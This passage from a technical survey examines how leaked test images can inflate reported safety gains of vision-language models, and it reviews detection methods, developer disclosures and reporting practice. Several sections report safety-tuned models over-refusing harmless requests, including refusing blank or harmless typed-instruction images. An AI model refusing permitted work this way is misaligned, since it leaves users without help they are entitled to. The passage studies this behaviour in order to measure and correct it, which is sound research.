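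The weakest result is for leakage diluted in a large training set. After one pass of training on RealWorldQA mixed with 665,000 other examples, the model scored 51.8% on the original items and 50.0% on the altered ones. The difference is eight questions out of 440, which could easily be chance, and the leak had not raised the score on the original items.

The altered items can also be too easy. Uncontaminated LLaVA scored 31.5 points higher on the altered version of MMStar, partly because the new pictures show the relevant detail more clearly. If contamination reduced that gain by 20 points, the model would still gain more than 11, and the test would not detect the contamination. An auditor should therefore compare a model's change in score with that of other models, even though the method does not require it.

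### Guessing whether one item was in training

Membership inference estimates whether an item was in a model's training data. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2026) does this by making 24 altered versions of the item's text, deleting, repeating, swapping or replacing words. It then measures the model's loss on each version, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. A trained classifier uses the changes in loss and in meaning to estimate the probability that the model was trained on the item.

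The classifier was trained and tested on models fine-tuned on known items. When training and testing used the same image model, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was between 0.96 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. When the classifier was applied to a different model, the AUC fell as low as 0.66.

FiMMIA needs the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Its experiments also leave the image unchanged, so they show little about image-only leakage.

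Emelyanov and colleagues report that FiMMIA almost entirely agrees with MM-Detect, but their figures for twelve pairs of model and benchmark do not support this. FiMMIA flagged at least 10% of the items in half of the pairs where MM-Detect found a fall (two of four) and in half of the pairs where it found none (four of eight).

#### Members and non-members that differ in other ways

To evaluate a method for detecting training images, researchers need images that were in training (members) and images that were not (non-members). VL-MIA/Flickr, a common test set, takes its non-members from photographs collected after the models were trained. A method could therefore score well just by telling newer photographs from older ones.

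*OpenLVLM-MIA* (Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues, 2025) separated training images from non-training images with an AUC of 0.949 using only DINOv2 descriptors, without querying the model under test. Emelyanov and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.991 with simple image features, compared with 0.942 for the best published attack on the same dataset.

Miyamoto and colleagues trained a LLaVA-style model entirely on public data, so they knew which images it had seen. For each of three training stages, they chose 1,000 images used in training (members) and 1,000 similar non-members. Ten versions of existing membership inference attacks had AUCs between 0.407 and 0.527, where 0.5 is chance. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best of them found only 7.8% of the members.

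Training images were excluded from the non-members by comparing MD5 hashes, which miss resized and recompressed copies. Some non-members may therefore have near-duplicates in the training data, which would make the attacks look slightly worse than they are, but a few such copies could not explain results this close to chance.

A newer method, *DistractMIA* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2026), needs only a model's written answers. It pastes a small unrelated object into an image, asks the model for several descriptions, and measures how much the object changes them. The idea is that the descriptions should change less if the model was trained on the image. The average AUC on VL-MIA/Flickr was 0.916 for groups of ten images, but with that dataset the result may partly reflect the age of the photographs. The method would be more convincing if it also worked on the balanced set.

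A medical audit by Xu and colleagues shows why control models matter too. Two of its likelihood-based detectors flagged several models, but they also flagged BLIP-2, which could not plausibly have trained on the medical questions. Xu and colleagues advise against relying on either detector alone. A third test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark in its published order than in random orders. On SLAKE, this test flagged Qwen2.5-VL but not BLIP-2, which is better evidence that Qwen2.5-VL had trained on the benchmark file.

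### Applying the tests to refusals

None of these experiments used items whose correct output is a free-text refusal. The closest may be ruHHH-Image, a FiMMIA dataset whose name suggests the "helpful, honest, harmless" standard for AI assistants. But it is multiple-choice, and FiMMIA's main results combine it with other image datasets.

Most safety items have no answer options, so tests that shuffle the options can't be used on them. Missing-word tests and methods that use loss would reveal little if applied to the response, because any model with safety training can predict a stock refusal such as "I can't help with that," whether or not it has seen the item. Both methods would have to use the wording of the request instead.

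Altered images are more promising. An auditor could change the header on the exam paper from "Not to be opened before Monday" to "Practice paper", so that the right response changes from refusal to help. A model that had memorized the refusal might still refuse, but so might an uncontaminated model that is overcautious. The auditor would therefore also need new pairs of the same kind, made from photographs that no model was trained on.

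Suppose a model responds correctly to 95% of the original items and 60% of the altered ones, a fall of 35 points. On the new pairs, it responds correctly to 90% of the unsafe versions and 80% of the harmless ones, a fall of 10 points. The 25-point difference between the two falls could come from contamination, provided the two sets are equally difficult. Rewritten safety tests such as SDEval could supply some of the altered items.

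DistractMIA might also transfer, because it only requires the model to describe the picture. It would fail on images the model refuses to describe.

If such a test finds nothing, the item may still have been in training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models (2025)* reports that memorization-based detectors found barely any evidence of contamination after extensive training on test items with worked reasoning. Those were text models, but developers also train vision-language models to reason. *EvalSafetyGap (2026)* recommends recording, among other things, a detector's false positives and the time between a benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. Outsiders can often check the dates without access to the model.

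### What Anthropic has disclosed

Developers can search their own training data, so their disclosures may be more informative than any outside test. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 7, 2026) covers two image benchmarks. According to *Section 6*, an online summary of its capabilities chapter, a large fraction of the images in MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions, entered the training data through textbooks and homework sites. Anthropic omitted the MMMU-Pro results because new versions of equal difficulty are hard to make.

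For CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, most of the question-and-answer pairs were in the training text. Anthropic kept this benchmark and also tested the model on rewritten items held out of training. The model scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the rewritten items. According to the summary, this suggests that memorization had little effect, but that inference depends on the two versions being equally hard. If the rewritten items were easier, as many of the altered MMStar items were, the slightly higher score on them could hide an effect of memorization.

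According to *Benchmark Contamination*, another page of the same summary, keeping test items out of training data gets harder as benchmarks age. It is especially hard for image benchmarks because their source material, such as textbooks and figures from papers, is widely redistributed.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on decontamination. Anthropic lists deduplication and classification among its filtering methods for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Deduplication removes repeated training items, but it does not remove a test image that appears only once in the training data.

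Reporting that "a large fraction" of a benchmark is contaminated is enough to justify dropping it, but not to calculate how much the copies could have changed its score. That calculation requires a leakage rate and the detector and threshold used to measure it, which *FineVision* provides for open training data. MMMU-Pro and CharXiv are both capability benchmarks, and it is unclear whether any developer of a closed model has published a similar check for an image safety test.

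## How contamination should qualify a reported safety or alignment gain

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on safety examples and reports that its attack success rate fell from 80% to 1%. An audit then finds copies of some test images in the fine-tuning data. Because the auditor knows which items have copies, they can estimate how much smaller the gain would be without them. The result may also have other weaknesses that removing the copied images will not fix.

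### What VLGuard's results can show

In 2024, Zong and colleagues fine-tuned existing vision-language models on VLGuard's 2,000 images. They mixed in 5,000 ordinary examples from each model's original training data, because a model trained on VLGuard alone refused many harmless questions. They then measured attack success rates on VLGuard's own test items and on FigStep, whose pictures of typed instructions come from a different source.

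| Test | LLaVA-v1.5-7B, before | After | MiniGPT-v2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, harmless image with unsafe request | 87.46% | 0.90% | 88.17% | 5.19% |
| VLGuard, harmful image | 72.62% | 0.23% | 87.33% | 12.37% |
| FigStep | 90.40% | 0.00% | 93.60% | 2.00% |

The two VLGuard rows cover 558 and 442 items. Across these 1,000 items, LLaVA's rates correspond to 809 successful attacks before fine-tuning and 6 after.

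Copied images alone cannot explain a result this close to zero. If half of the test items had copies in the fine-tuning data, and all six successes were in the other half, the rate on clean items would be only 6 in 500, or 1.2%. This assumes that a copy affects only the item it matches. Copies in the pretraining data matter less for this comparison, because the model was trained on them before both measurements. They would matter more when comparing two models with different pretraining data.

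The team found similar evidence when they fine-tuned LLaVA on 500 VLGuard images after removing all privacy-related samples. The model's attack success rate on the harmful privacy images in the test still fell to zero. Copies of those images are very unlikely to have caused the drop, since the safety data no longer included that category.

FigStep tests whether the training carries over to another kind of image. VLGuard's images come from datasets older than FigStep, so they are very unlikely to include FigStep's pictures, and contamination probably doesn't explain the fall from 90.4% to zero. The model may instead have learned to refuse any picture of typed instructions.

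In *DREAM*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this with harmless instructions in FigStep's format. Three models refused none of them before fine-tuning on VLGuard and all of them afterwards. The fine-tuned models also refused 68% to 82% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench, a test of over-refusal with images. Zong and colleagues had checked for over-refusal only with text questions, where the loss was much milder. The share of harmless questions that LLaVA answered fell from 91.2% to 80.8%.

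The scoring method can also change the gain. On the same 442 harmful images, the original LLaVA-v1.5-7B had an attack success rate of 72.6% in the VLGuard study and 38.5% in Liu and colleagues' study. The fine-tuned model's rate was 0.23% in both. The gain is therefore 72 points in one study and 38 in the other, probably because the two teams judged the responses differently.

### Gains reported in 2025 and 2026

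Later methods show a similar contrast between tests that resemble the training data and tests from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, trains on VLGuard's prompts but teaches the model to identify each risk in the image and the text before it answers. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* introduces MIRage, which trains on pairs of images and on responses that reason about them. The same pipeline produced its training set and its test set, MIS.

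SIUO is the outside test for both methods. Each item combines an image and a request that look harmless separately but are unsafe together.

| Fine-tuning and base model | Attack success on a related test | Safe responses on SIUO |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard, LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 38.5% to 0.2% (VLGuard, harmful images) | 10.8% to 35.9% |
| DREAM, LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 38.5% to 0.2% (VLGuard, harmful images) | 10.8% to 38.3% |
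| MIRage, InternVL2.5-8B | 80.1% to 0.2% (MIS, easy part) | 24.9% to 71.3% |

All three fine-tuned models have almost no failures on the related test, but between 29% and 64% of their SIUO responses are unsafe. SIUO is harder, so the difference does not measure contamination, but it does show that a near-zero failure rate on a related test poorly predicts how the model will handle other situations.

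*Rethinking Bottlenecks* also used MSSBench, which pairs one request with an image that makes it safe and another that makes it unsafe. Fine-tuning InternVL2.5-8B on VLGuard raised its accuracy on the unsafe versions from 3.0% to 60.3% but lowered it on the safe ones from 99.7% to 63.3%. When the researchers replaced the safe images with a blank white picture, the model refused 49% of the requests, versus 43% with the real images, and memory of particular photographs cannot explain refusals of a blank picture.

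Some recent papers report how close each test is to the training data. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies requests to locate things in a picture, labels its three main safety tests as a held-out split of a dataset used in training (659 items from VLSU), a held-out dataset (14,578 items from BBQ-V), and a held-out domain (164 items from Asimov-2.0). These labels make it clear that the smallest set, Asimov-2.0, is the best evidence about unfamiliar situations.

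### A worked case with 120 copied images

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 unsafe items, each with its own image, fine-tuning with method A cuts the attack success rate from 60% to 10%. An audit then finds copies of 120 of the test images in method A's fine-tuning data. Method B, trained on different data without these copies, reaches 11%.

| | All 1,000 items | 120 matched items | 880 clean items |
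|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 600 (60.0%) | 72 (60.0%) | 528 (60.0%) |
| After method A | 100 (10.0%) | 2 (1.7%) | 98 (11.1%) |
| After method B | 110 (11.0%) | 15 (12.5%) | 95 (10.8%) |

On the clean subset, method A's gain is 48.9 points instead of 50. Even if all 120 matched attacks would have succeeded without the copies, the overall attack success rate would be 21.8% (218 of 1,000), and the gain would still be 38.2 points.

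The clean subset probably contains some copies that the search missed. If the search finds 80% of copies, the true total is about 150, and about 30 of them are among the 880 "clean" items. If attacks on these 30 also succeed 1.7% of the time, they account for about half a success, and the rate on the remaining 850 items is about 97.5 in 850, or 11.5%. The correction is small here but would be larger with a weaker detector.

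The comparison with method B is much more fragile. Method A leads by one point on all the items, but B leads by 0.3 points on the clean ones. This happens if 13 of B's 110 successes are on matched items, which is about as many as its overall success rate would predict.

Neither lead is reliable anyway. With 1,000 items and rates near 10%, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 2.6 points if the two methods' failures are independent, and smaller if they mostly fail on the same items. So this amount of contamination barely affects the claim that method A works, but it undermines the claim that A is better than B.

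Published leads can be even smaller. *Rethinking Bottlenecks* compares MIRage with a version of VLGuard whose responses include reasoning. MIRage's attack success rate is 0.12 points lower on MM-SafetyBench and 0.46 points lower on JailbreakV, and the two methods tie on FigStep. A few leaked items or chance could change how the methods rank.

### When the images are not copies

A gain may fail to carry over to new situations even if no test image has a copy in training, for example because the training and test data come from the same sources. VLGuard's training and test sets draw on the same five datasets, so a model can learn what those datasets look like. MIRage's training and test images come from the same image generator, and its pipeline starts by extracting unsafe objects and topics from existing safety benchmarks.

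Training and benchmark labels can also share a source. For SafeAtlas-VL, the guard-model dataset, Wang and colleagues used the same three judge models to label requests and responses in both the training set and the benchmark. A guard model trained on these labels could score well partly by learning the judges' mistakes.

As *Safety Mirage* found, a fine-tuned model may also be relying on superficial wording in the requests.

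A request can also reveal the harm without the image, a flaw that Hu and colleagues call visual leakage. They measured it by having a judge model classify the image-request pairs in four safety datasets, then the requests alone. In VLSafe, the model classified 91.35% of the pairs as unsafe, and in 91.08% of the pairs it also classified the request alone as unsafe. The difference was below one percentage point in all four datasets.

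VLSBench has 2,241 items with neutral requests, so the model has to use the image. Hu and colleagues compared text-only safety training with VLGuard training on LLaVA-v1.5-7B:

| Training | Safe responses on SafeBench | Safe responses on VLSBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 6.6% |
| Text only | 96.4% | 14.0% |
| VLGuard | 99.2% | 21.3% |

VLGuard training adds 49 points on SafeBench but only 15 on VLSBench. SafeBench is the question set used in FigStep, but in the version Hu and colleagues describe, the text repeats what the picture shows. In Zong and colleagues' FigStep test, text-only training lowered the attack success rate only from 90.4% to 87.0%. An auditor therefore needs to know which version of a test the developers used.

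VLSBench images still need to be checked for copies in the training data, because some come from COCO and UnsafeBench, and a model may well have seen those in pretraining.

Removing matched items helps with only one of these problems:

| Possible cause of the gain | What removing matched items does | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Copied images | Shows the score without the known copies | Compare matched and clean items |
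| Same sources in training and test | Little, because similar images remain | Use a test from other sources |
| Superficial wording | Little, because the wording remains | Use requests written independently |
| Requests that reveal the harm | Nothing, because the requests still reveal it | Ask the same questions without the images |

### Over-refusal and hallucination tests

Leaked images can make a safe model look worse on an over-refusal test. Suppose a test has 300 harmless requests, and 36 of the images also appear in the safety fine-tuning data, paired with refusals. The model refuses 30 of those 36 requests and 30 of the other 264. Its over-refusal rate is 20% overall but only 11.4% on the requests without leaked images. If the training data had paired the leaked images with helpful answers, they would probably have lowered the overall rate instead.

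A developer can reduce this problem by pairing each training image with both kinds of response, as VLGuard does for its harmless images. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) makes one refusal example and one harmless example from every COCO image its pipeline keeps. The paper tests on SIUO and describes the COCO and SIUO images as "disjoint by construction" because SIUO has its own images. That is good evidence against large-scale reuse, but a quick search for copies is still worthwhile.

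The same training data would cause a different problem on POPE, the object hallucination test. *Compositional Unalignment* considers all the images in COCO's 2017 training and validation splits, which very probably include POPE's 500 images. A model trained on the resulting examples might refuse some of POPE's questions, or answer them better because it has seen the images.

Captions and object labels are more likely to raise a hallucination score. According to *ESC*, POPE's hardest variant includes questions about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows only a knife. A model that remembers a caption or a list of labels for the image has an advantage on these questions.

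*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (2025) tests captioning on 5,000 COCO training images that do not overlap with the images used for its own training. This rules out copies between the two sets, but both come from COCO. If the base model had already trained on COCO, it could have seen the test images.

### Remedies

Reporting the score on clean items is usually the easiest remedy because it requires no new test or retraining. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a text-only safety study, found that 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts overlapped with its safety training data, 185 of them exactly, and reported results for the remaining prompts. Only 2 of 520 AdvBench prompts and 3 of 200 prompts in the unsafe part of XSTest overlapped. Because overlap can vary this much, each test is worth checking separately, even when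 they all measure refusals.

The clean subset may have a different mix of items from the full test. If most of the matched items are memes, for example, the clean score is weaker evidence about performance on memes. The auditor should report how many items remain in each category and avoid comparing one model's clean score with another model's full score.

Developers can also remove matches before training, which keeps the whole test usable. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) describes comparing the images and text in all its safety training data, including the data for rival methods, with two test suites and removing the matches. One suite, USB, combines 13 safety datasets, including VLGuard, which one of the rival methods trains on. If the researchers had cleaned only their own training data, that method could have benefited from leaked items.

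#### Fresh and private images

Building a test from new images avoids old copies altogether. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that finds recent images for MMBench, a general capability test, and writes new questions about them. The pipeline produced about 5,900 items, and each update costs about $30 and takes one to two hours. A manual check found that 96% of the answers were correct. Models showed weaker signs of memorization on the new version, and six models ranked in a similar order on both versions (rank correlation 0.83).

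However, the image searches select for recent uploads, which may include old photographs that someone has uploaded again, so a search for copies is still useful, at least in the training data that an auditor can reach. It is also unclear how well the pipeline would work for safety tests, which need images of particular kinds of harm and careful judgments about the right response.

The owner of a test can get better protection against copies by taking new photographs and keeping them private, but then outsiders can't inspect the items. The protection may also weaken with use, because testing a closed model requires sending the images to the developer's service, and the developer could keep them.

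#### Rewritten tests

Rewriting an existing test takes less work than collecting a new one. *SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) alters the requests, the images or both by replacing words, mixing languages, adding objects, changing a picture's style or generating a new picture from a description. An AI model then checks that the new item keeps the original meaning. The main results use the two changes that lowered scores most: replacing up to five words in the request, and moving the request into a picture of text, as FigStep does.

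| Model | MLLMGuard, original | Rewritten | VLSBench, original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 24.7% | 58.5% | 52.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.4% | 51.9% | 47.3% | 44.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 39.0% | 21.4% | 13.8% | 8.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 18.8% | 14.7% | 6.6% | 3.3% |

The figures are the share of responses that were safe or, for MLLMGuard, another safety benchmark, both safe and responsible. Wang and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models may have memorized safe answers, and conclude that rewriting greatly reduces the leakage problem.

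The main objection is that the rewritten items may simply be harder. Wang and colleagues chose the changes for their effect on scores, and they list greater difficulty among the method's aims. Moving a request into a picture is a known attack, so it should lower a model's score even if the model has never seen the test.

Their separate trials on InternVL-Chat-V1.5 also do not isolate the effect of memorized images. Replacing words while keeping the original picture lowered the model's MLLMGuard score from 40.2% to 26.9%, and generating a new picture lowered it to 26.1%. Simple changes such as padding, flips and altered colours lowered it only to 36.5%. The drop with new pictures could mean that memorized images had inflated the original score, or that the new pictures were harder to interpret.

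Differences between studies can be larger than the effect of rewriting. GPT-4o gave safe responses to 58.5% of the original VLSBench items in this study, but to only 21.4% in the study by Hu and colleagues. The two studies may have used different model versions or judging methods.

The auditor can distinguish memorization from added difficulty by making the same changes to fresh items and comparing the two drops in score. Without this control, a rewritten test still measures the model's robustness, but not how much contamination affected the original score.

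### What to report

A contamination statement should appear beside the safety result, because a reader who sees only the headline gain cannot correct it. The following example uses the invented case of method A, with further invented details:

> Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 60.0% to 10.0% on all 1,000 items, and from 60.0% to 11.1% on the 880 items with no known copy in the data searched. The auditors searched 40,000 safety fine-tuning images and 600,000 instruction-tuning images with SSCD and reviewed every pair with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. They confirmed copies of 120 test images: 70 in grade 1 (training text that does not help determine the right response), 14 in grade 2 (a caption that reveals the right response), 20 in grade 3 (a different request, with 17 refusals and 3 helpful answers), 4 in grade 4 (the same request with the opposite response) and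 12 in grade 5 (the same request with the same kind of response). The search found 160 of 200 planted copies with typical edits (80% recall), so it probably missed about 30 more copies. The auditors could not search the vision encoder's training data. On a test from other sources, the attack success rate fell from 55% to 21%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 4% to 9%.

Two papers are useful examples for parts of such a statement. *FineVision* names its detector and threshold, and *20/20 Vision Language Models* gives a separate figure for each of the most affected benchmarks. A safety report would also need the number of affected test items.

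A short checklist for authors and reviewers:

- Corpora searched, with their versions, sizes and training stages
- Detector, including how it prepares images and whether it handles flips and crops
- Threshold, and whether the auditors set it before they saw the results
- Measured recall, with the number and kinds of planted copies
- Confirmed matches by grade, counted in test items, with refusals and helpful answers listed separately
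- Scores on all items and on clean items, before and after training, for every model compared
- What the auditors could not check, such as undisclosed pretraining data or images that are no longer available
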